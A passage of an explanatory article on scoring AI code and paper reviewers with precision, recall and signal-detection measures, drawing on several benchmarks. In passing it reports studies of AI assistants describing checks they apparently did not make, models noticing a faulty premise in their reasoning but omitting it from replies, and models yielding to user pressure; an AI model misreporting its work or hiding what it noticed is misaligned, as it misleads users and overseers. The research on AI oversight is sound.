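| Tool | Precision | Recall | Rank on F0.5 | Rank on F1 | Rank on F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76% | 47% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CodeRabbit | 55% | 50% | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Greptile | 73% | 37% | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Cursor | 69% | 35% | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Among 15 tools compared over a longer period, CodeRabbit ranked first on recall but 14th on precision, while Graphite ranked second on precision but 14th on recall. The rank correlation between F0.5 and F2 was only 0.27, so a vendor could often find a reputable metric that ranks its product highly. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools are in the ranking, although neither company came first on F1.

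These inversions don't show which tools are better at finding errors, because they could arise if every tool had the same sensitivity but a different threshold. Each team also chose its own tool, so the tools reviewed different code.

F1 also doesn't show whether a change in the score came mainly from precision or recall. Across all the tools, F1 fell from 62.5% on code changes of up to 50 lines to 34.8% on those of at least 1,000 lines. Recall fell by 34 points and precision by only 10, so a programmer with a large code change mainly needs to know that the tool will miss a larger share of the errors.

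### Genuine flaws that are missing from the list

Scorers often count any comment as a false claim if it matches nothing on their list of known errors. This lowers the precision of any reviewer who finds real flaws that aren't on the list.

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 code changes, each with one known bug. They took bugs that programmers had fixed in well-known open-source projects and traced each one back to the change that introduced it. The reviewers saw that change and had to find the bug. A language model sorted their comments into hits on the known bug, valid suggestions about something else, and noise. Precision counts only the hits as correct, while a second score, the usefulness rate, also counts the valid suggestions.

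| GPT-5.2 reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 | Usefulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 27.0% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 83.6% |
| Repeated self-review | 32.8% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 66.1% |

The judge thought more than four fifths of the comments were worthwhile, even though precision was only 3.6%. The percentages imply that the single-pass reviewer made about 1,300 comments, so even if it had found all 174 bugs, its precision would have been only about 13%.

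The missing flaws also affect the ranking. The second reviewer, which went back over its work to look for bugs it had missed, had better recall, precision and F1 than the first. It also made fewer unmatched comments, but more of them were noise, roughly 380 against 220. The argument about deleting comments at random would still rank it higher, because that argument assumes that unmatched comments are false. Pereira and colleagues conclude that pressing a reviewer to find more bugs adds noise, which F1 alone would not have shown here. The usefulness rate is also limited, because a language model decides what is valid and a minor suggestion counts as much as a serious bug.

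CodeReviewBench gives evidence of gaps in a more carefully made list. Besides the GitHub data, it has 50 code changes for which experts listed 136 issues. The researchers grouped similar comments that matched nothing on the list and found 41 concerns that at least three independently developed tools had raised. Many of the most common were real bugs, including a security hole that would let an attacker run scripts on a web page. Agreement between tools isn't proof, since they may make the same mistakes, but if even half of these concerns are real, the list is missing a substantial number of issues. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes measured precision too low and measured recall too high, since the missing issues also belong in the denominator of recall.

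The choice of list can change how the tools rank. For the 11 tools in both parts of CodeReviewBench, the rankings from programmers' actions and from the experts' list had a correlation of 0.69 for precision but −0.05 for F1, which is essentially no agreement. The researchers attribute the difference to recall, because programmers fix what matters to them at the time, while experts list everything they notice. With only 11 tools, even the agreement on precision is uncertain.

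An incomplete list of errors most hurts the scores of reviewers who find errors that its makers missed. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested models against the comments that human reviewers had made on 350 code changes. The best models detected at most 31% of the issues raised in those comments. A bug that every human reviewer overlooked isn't on the list, so finding it can't improve a model's recall.

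The effect could also matter for A and B. Suppose their scorers had counted unmatched comments as false without checking them, and half of each reviewer's unmatched comments were genuine. Leaving those comments out would raise A's F1 from 0.63 to 0.69 and B's from 0.53 to 0.67. Most of A's lead would disappear because B had more unmatched comments.

### Precision and recall from different errors

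If the list of known errors is incomplete, people can check every claim instead. In *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 263 of the 316 problems that an AI checker flagged in published papers, a precision of 83%. Many of the false claims arose because the notation was unusual or the PDF was converted to text incorrectly. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root sign, so the checker reported the formula as wrong.

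Verifying the checker's claims doesn't show which errors it missed, so the researchers measured recall on 90 planted errors, six in each of 15 altered copies of their own papers. The checker caught 60% of them.

Both figures are informative, and the paper reports them separately. Combining them would give an F1 of 0.70, which wouldn't measure the checker's performance on either set of errors. Applying it to natural errors would require assuming that the checker also catches 60% of them. In that case, the papers where the 263 confirmed mistakes were found would contain about 438 mistakes in total. If natural errors are harder to notice than planted ones and the checker catches only 30%, there would be about 877, and F1 would be 0.44.

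The precision doesn't apply directly to the planted errors either, because it depends on how many errors there are to find. The checker made 53 false claims in 60 papers. At the same rate, it would make about 13 in the 15 altered copies. It caught 54 planted errors, so its precision for them would be about 80%. If the researchers had planted one error per copy instead of six, it would have caught about 9, and its precision would have been about 40%.

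The papers in the two tests also differed. The precision test used a random sample of 60 papers in which the checker had already reported at least one potentially serious mistake. Such papers may contain more real errors than usual, which would raise precision, or more passages that the checker wrongly reports as errors, which would lower it. The recall test used only five original papers, all by members of the research team, who also chose the errors to plant.

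## Study designs that make sensitivity measurable

A finished review doesn't show how many sound passages the reviewer considered and accepted. Experimenters can get that number by choosing the sound material in advance and recording how reviewers respond to it. The table lists four designs that do this.

| Design | What reviewers see | What they answer | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
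| Mixed documents | Flawed and clean documents, one at a time | Does this document contain an error? | H and F per document, so d′ and c | One answer per document read |
| Matched pairs | One version of each document, with or without the planted error | A verdict or a free review | The same, with everything but the error held constant | Two versions of everything |
| Forced choice | Two versions side by side | Which one is flawed? | ROC area, with no threshold for complaining | The comparison can reveal where the error is |
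| Rated passages | A document with marked passages | How likely is each passage to be wrong? | ROC area, slope and d-sub-a | Many ratings, and reviewers know where to look |

### Clean documents among flawed ones

When reviewers give a verdict on each document, the document is the unit of analysis. H is the share of flawed documents they reject and F is the share of clean documents they reject, so the usual formulas give d′ and c.

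*Beyond Accuracy* used such verdicts to test five language models as overseers of an AI assistant. In each of 19 tasks, the assistant recommended a restaurant to a user with several requirements. In the flawed version, its recommendation broke one requirement, such as an expensive restaurant for a user on a budget. The overseers saw customer reviews that exposed the problem, then accepted or rejected the recommendation.

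The researchers also varied how much the assistant wrote about the checks it had supposedly made. When the customer reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, a detailed account raised false alarms from 39% to 60% of correct recommendations. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the overseers became more suspicious, with c moving from −0.94 to −1.59. Their ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, measured by d′, didn't fall.

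To measure sensitivity, experimenters need errors that reviewers sometimes miss. Because the errors in this study were too easy, the evidence about d′ is weaker than the evidence about false alarms. Overseers given the detailed account caught every error, so d′ depended on the correction for perfect scores. With a fifth as many judgments, the same perfect record would have given a d′ of about 2.1 instead of 2.7.

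A suspicious overseer can also score a hit for the wrong reason, by rejecting a flawed recommendation over an imaginary problem. The researchers therefore asked overseers for their reasons, and in 98% of hits the overseer named the requirement that the restaurant actually broke.

This design suits long documents less well, because few of them are free of errors. If a reviewer rejected a "clean" paper because of a genuine mistake, the rejection would be scored as a false alarm. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors only in papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted, partly to make such genuine mistakes less likely. The design also requires more reading. Reviewer A produced 20 hits and misses by reading one document, but would have to read 20 flawed documents to produce as many verdicts on errors.

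### Matched pairs

If the flawed documents are also longer or more technical than the clean ones, reviewers may be responding to those differences. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar problem in *Correction or Manipulation?*. They tested whether language models gave way more readily to users who were right than to users who were wrong, but the questions differed between the two cases and may not have been equally difficult.

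Matched pairs avoid this by changing only the error. Dong and colleagues also made the same words appear in right and wrong answers. They asked models whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, then asked the same about a dehumidifier. A model that approves of humidifiers in any room gets one humidifier question right and the other wrong.

Experimenters can prepare 40 alterations to one document and make two copies, each with a different half of the alterations. Each reviewer should read only one copy, because reading one would reveal the alterations in the other. Every reviewer then sees 20 altered passages and 20 that are intact in their copy but altered in the other.

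This works even when reviewers comment freely. An objection to an altered passage is a hit, and an objection to one of the 20 intact passages is a false alarm. Scorers should apply the same standard to both, without knowing which copy the reviewer had. Suppose reviewer A objects to 12 altered passages and 1 intact one, while reviewer B objects to 16 and 4. A's d′ is then 1.90 and B's is 1.68, and calculating them doesn't require a choice between counting sentences and counting paragraphs. These values describe only the chosen passages, so they leave out false claims about the rest of the document.

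### RPCBench and its 400 pairs

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses matched pairs without asking models to look for errors. It contains 4,623 recommendation requests that rest on a faulty premise. For example, one user wants a book in large print, but the catalogue doesn't record font sizes. A good assistant should point this out instead of simply recommending a book.

Chen and colleagues gave eleven models 400 pairs of requests, one clean and one corrupted in each pair, to check whether models also object to valid requests. The models produced 4,400 replies to each kind. Three language models judged whether each reply identified a faulty premise.

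| | Objected | Did not object | Rate of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted requests | 2,176 | 2,224 | 49.45% |
| Clean requests | 24 | 4,376 | 0.55% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models weren't just being sceptical of everything, which is clearly right. They also describe detection as the main bottleneck, since models that noticed a problem usually diagnosed it well. But a low catch rate with almost no false alarms is also what a strict threshold produces. From the pooled rates,

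d′ = z(0.4945) − z(0.0055) = −0.01 + 2.55 = 2.53

c = −(−0.01 − 2.55)/2 = 1.28

A d′ of 2.5 is fairly high, and the threshold, c, is far from neutral. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, the models would catch 90% of the corrupted requests and object to 10% of the clean ones. On this reading, about four fifths of the misses are due to the threshold.

The models' recorded reasoning somewhat supports this interpretation. Seven of the models produced 31,172 replies with reasoning that the researchers could examine. In 6,625 cases, the model identified the faulty premise in its reasoning but didn't mention it in its reply. That was 27% of the cases in which a model's reasoning had identified the problem, and the figure was 73% for requests that left out necessary information. Perhaps the models treated suggesting something as more helpful than asking for details. However, the clean-request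 test counted objections only in the final replies, so it doesn't show how often unfounded doubts appeared in the reasoning.

The pooled d′ is only a rough guide. Across the full benchmark, individual models caught between 19% and 60% of the faulty premises, so 2.53 may not describe any of them. A separate d′ for each model would rest on only about two false alarms. Difficulty also varied greatly by kind of error. The models caught 10% of the requests with missing information and 77% of those that depended on unavailable information. If both kinds had a false-alarm rate of 0.55%, d′ would be about 1.3 for the first and 3.3 for the second. Even with a threshold lenient enough to flag 10% of clean requests, the models would miss about half of the requests with missing information.

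Such a mix of easy and hard errors also makes equal spread doubtful. The next table shows the catch rates that the pooled result implies at more lenient thresholds, for three possible slopes of the ROC curve on z axes.

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate, slope 1 | Slope 0.8 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% (observed) | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 2% | 68% | 65% | 59% |
| 10% | 89% | 84% | 73% |

A lower threshold helps in every column, but how much depends on a slope that nobody has measured. Small scoring mistakes also affect d′. In a check of 500 replies, people agreed with the automated judges about detection 95% of the time. If the judges had missed some false alarms and the true false-alarm rate were 2%, d′ would be 2.04.

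### Why getting both versions right is not enough

Chen and colleagues also report a paired score, the share of pairs in which a model objected to the corrupted request and accepted the clean one. It was 49.05%, or 2,158 pairs. This score penalises models that object to everything and models that object to nothing, but it still depends on the threshold for objecting. The next table shows this for a d′ of 2.53, assuming independent answers to the two versions.

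| Threshold (c) | Corrupted requests caught | Clean requests flagged | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 49% | 0.55% | 49% |
| 0.64 | 73% | 3% | 71% |
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| −1.28 | 99% | 51% | 49% |

The paired score rises from 49% to 80% and falls back to 49%, while sensitivity stays constant. When false alarms are as rare as in RPCBench, the paired score nearly equals the catch rate.

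The counts also suggest that the answers within a pair weren't quite independent. Of the 24 false alarms, 18 came from pairs in which the model also objected to the corrupted version. If the answers had been independent, about 12 would have. Some requests may look suspicious in either version.

### A choice between two versions

In a forced choice, the reviewer sees a flawed and a clean version together and has to say which is flawed. The reviewer doesn't decide whether to complain, and the expected share of correct choices equals the ROC area. In the earlier example, yes/no scores put the wrong person ahead, but Brady and colleagues calculate that in a forced choice Tim would be correct 87.8% of the time and John 78.9%, which ranks them correctly.

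Reviewers can still favour one position. Brady and colleagues describe a word-memory experiment in which people tended to choose the word on the left, and an eye-tracking study in which people sometimes answered without looking at both options. They recommend putting the right answer on each side half the time, telling participants so, and checking the answers for a preference for one side.

Experimenters can also correct for a preference by treating "the left version is flawed" as the "yes" answer. If H is the share of "left" answers when the left version is flawed, and F is the share when the right version is, then

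d′ = (z(H) − z(F))/√2

The formula includes √2 because a comparison draws on evidence from two items. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time when the flawed version is on the left and 70% of the time when it is on the right. H is 0.90 and F is 0.30, which gives a d′ of 1.28. Using the overall accuracy of 80% would give 1.19.

Forced choices are often too easy. A d′ of 2.53 corresponds to 96% correct, which leaves little room to distinguish good reviewers from excellent ones. Cacioli had this problem with four-choice factual questions. Two of the models answered 97.5% and 94.5% of the questions correctly, too close to perfect for a useful comparison with their confidence scores.

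A reviewer given a long paper both with and without an error can look for the sentence that differs and judge only that sentence. The test then measures whether reviewers recognise an error once they are looking at the right sentence, but not whether they would have found it. Pairing two different papers prevents this shortcut but brings back the unwanted differences that matched pairs are meant to remove.

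### Ratings for marked passages, and the problem of directed search

Experimenters can leave the document whole, mark some passages in it, both flawed and sound, and ask reviewers how likely each is to be wrong. Every reviewer must then rate the same passages, so experimenters can calculate the ROC area and d-sub-a from the ratings in the usual way.

Reviewers' confidence ratings are useful only if they tend to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, one overseer's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Ratings like these add almost nothing to the verdicts. Errors that consist of a conflict between two passages also need special treatment, because marking the passages separately may hide the conflict, while marking them together points reviewers to it.

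Marking passages shows reviewers where to look, so they may recognise an error they would have skimmed past in an ordinary reading. The resulting d′ may therefore not describe free review at all. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked specifically for errors. In Alharbi's audit, the instruction to cross-check claims nearly doubled the catch rate, though it was a much weaker hint than a mark beside the sentence.

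Experimenters can deal with this by collecting free comments first and ratings afterwards. The free comments show what reviewers do without help, and the marks can't influence comments that are already written. The ratings then help explain the misses. Reviewer A missed eight planted errors. If A later rates five of them as more suspicious than nearly all the sound passages, A can recognise those five when directed to them. If A rates the other three as certainly sound, a lower threshold would not have helped A find them.

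The ratings can't show whether A noticed the five errors during the first reading but didn't mention them, or saw them only on the second look. Either way, the ratings shouldn't replace the free review's results. A may also give low ratings to passages A didn't comment on earlier, to be consistent. A second group of reviewers who only rate the passages would show whether writing a review first changes the ratings.

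### Moving the threshold on purpose

Ratings suggest what a reviewer would have reported at other thresholds. Experimenters can test this directly by changing the threshold, for example by telling reviewers to report only definite errors in some documents and anything doubtful in others. Human reviewers should see different documents under each instruction, rotated so that each document appears equally often with each instruction. An AI model can review the same document under both instructions, in separate sessions.

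Payoffs can do the same job. Suppose half of the passages are flawed, and reviewers earn v points for each catch and lose w points for each false alarm. In the equal-variance model, the threshold that earns the most points is

c = ln(w/v)/d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, if catching an error matters three times as much as avoiding a false alarm, the best criterion c is −0.55, at which the reviewer catches 94% of errors and flags 33% of sound passages. If the payoffs are reversed, the best c is 0.55, and the reviewer catches 67% of errors and flags 6% of sound passages. Real reviewers usually shift their criterion less than this.

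Two such points are enough to estimate the slope:

slope = (z(H₁) − z(H₂)) / (z(F₁) − z(F₂))

Checking whether the line is straight requires a third point. Brady and colleagues warn that if people barely respond to the payoffs, the points cluster and reveal little about the curve. The method also assumes that the payoffs change only the threshold, and that reviewers hold it steady throughout each block of trials. Because the method takes more trials than ratings do, Brady and colleagues generally prefer ratings.

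An instruction may change sensitivity as well as the threshold, so a study needs to measure both. To help models distinguish good corrections from bad ones, Basta and colleagues told them to change an answer under pressure from a user only if a fresh check supported the change. When users claimed authority, the instruction raised GPT-6 Luna's threshold, c, by 0.82 without improving d′. When users only disagreed, d′ fell by 0.37. An instruction to be careful with error reports could have similar side effects.

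The wording of the question also matters. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake, so that "no" to the second question meant using the tool. Twelve of 16 models were reluctant to use tools under both wordings. In the other four, the apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "no". Studies of error finding could likewise ask half the time whether a passage is wrong and half the time whether it is sound.

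Researchers with access to a model's internals can move its threshold without any instruction. Dong and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with answering "yes" and added it while the model worked. One model's use of tools rose from 37% to 55% of requests, and its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. They chose the strength of this intervention partly to keep d′ within 25% of its original value, so d′ was stable partly by design. Better evidence comes from four models that they trained to imitate versions of themselves altered in this way. Thresholds moved on six outside tests, while the ROC area, available for five of those tests, changed by no more than 0.02.

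Limiting the number of claims is a cruder way to control the threshold. Xi and colleagues gave models papers with one planted error each and asked for up to ten suspicious excerpts per paper, ranked by importance. Counting every excerpt instead of the top three raised GPT-5's catch rate from 19.2% to 39.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 15.7% to 19.8%. If every model had to list exactly ten distinct excerpts, a model that caught more errors would also have fewer unmatched claims, so the ranking of models wouldn't depend on a count of sound passages. But ten was a maximum, so some models may have scored lower because they listed fewer.

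### Errors, documents and reviewers as samples

A study uses only some of the possible errors, documents and reviewers, and a different selection would have given a different result. The result also depends on how the experimenters choose the errors. Xi and colleagues discarded errors that the model could find again after writing them, which left only 7% of those written by GPT-5. Their catch rates therefore describe errors selected for being hard to find.

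Repeated reviews of the same error don't enlarge the sample of errors. Alharbi tested each of 145 planted errors in 72 reviews, combining two models, two prompts, three versions of the authors' identities, two formats and three repeats. This produced 10,440 judgments of the same 145 errors, so one unusually obvious error can add 72 catches.

Alharbi therefore clustered the analysis by error, using generalized estimating equations, a type of regression that allows results for the same error to be correlated. Ignoring that correlation can make the margin of error much too small. Under the ordinary prompt, the models caught 12.1% of the errors in 5,220 judgments. The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points if those judgments are treated as independent, but it would be about 3.8 points if results for the same error had a correlation of 0.5.

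Comparisons between prompts are less affected, because the same errors appeared under both prompts and their difficulty largely cancels out. Even after clustering by error, the instruction to cross-check doubled the odds of catching an error, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. But clustering by error doesn't account for errors that share a manuscript, and these manuscripts averaged 2.6 errors each. The audit also covered only two models, too few to estimate how much the effect would vary among AI reviewers in general.

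A bootstrap can preserve the same structure. Basta and colleagues resampled their questions and kept all conversations about the same question together. To generalise to other reviewers, researchers should resample reviewers as well as documents, and should have more than a handful of reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* had 4,551 judgments but only 19 tasks, so the researchers clustered by task and repeated the analysis with each task left out in turn. The effect of longer accounts on false alarms hardly changed, which rules out a single odd task as the cause.

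A regression can also model all three samples at once:

z(chance of flagging) = d′x − c + error effect + document effect + reviewer effect

Here x is ½ for a flawed passage and −½ for a sound one, so the model reduces to the equations for H and F when the other effects are zero. The error effect applies only to flawed passages. The model can also include a separate d′ for each reviewer, so that not every difference between reviewers is treated as a difference in threshold.

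The sample is far too small to compare A and B reliably. With 20 altered and 20 intact passages, the standard error of each reviewer's d′ is about 0.5, even if every judgment is independent. A's lead of 0.22 could easily be due to chance, and one more false alarm by A would reverse it. With 200 passages of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 0.15, but a true difference of 0.22 would still be hard to detect.
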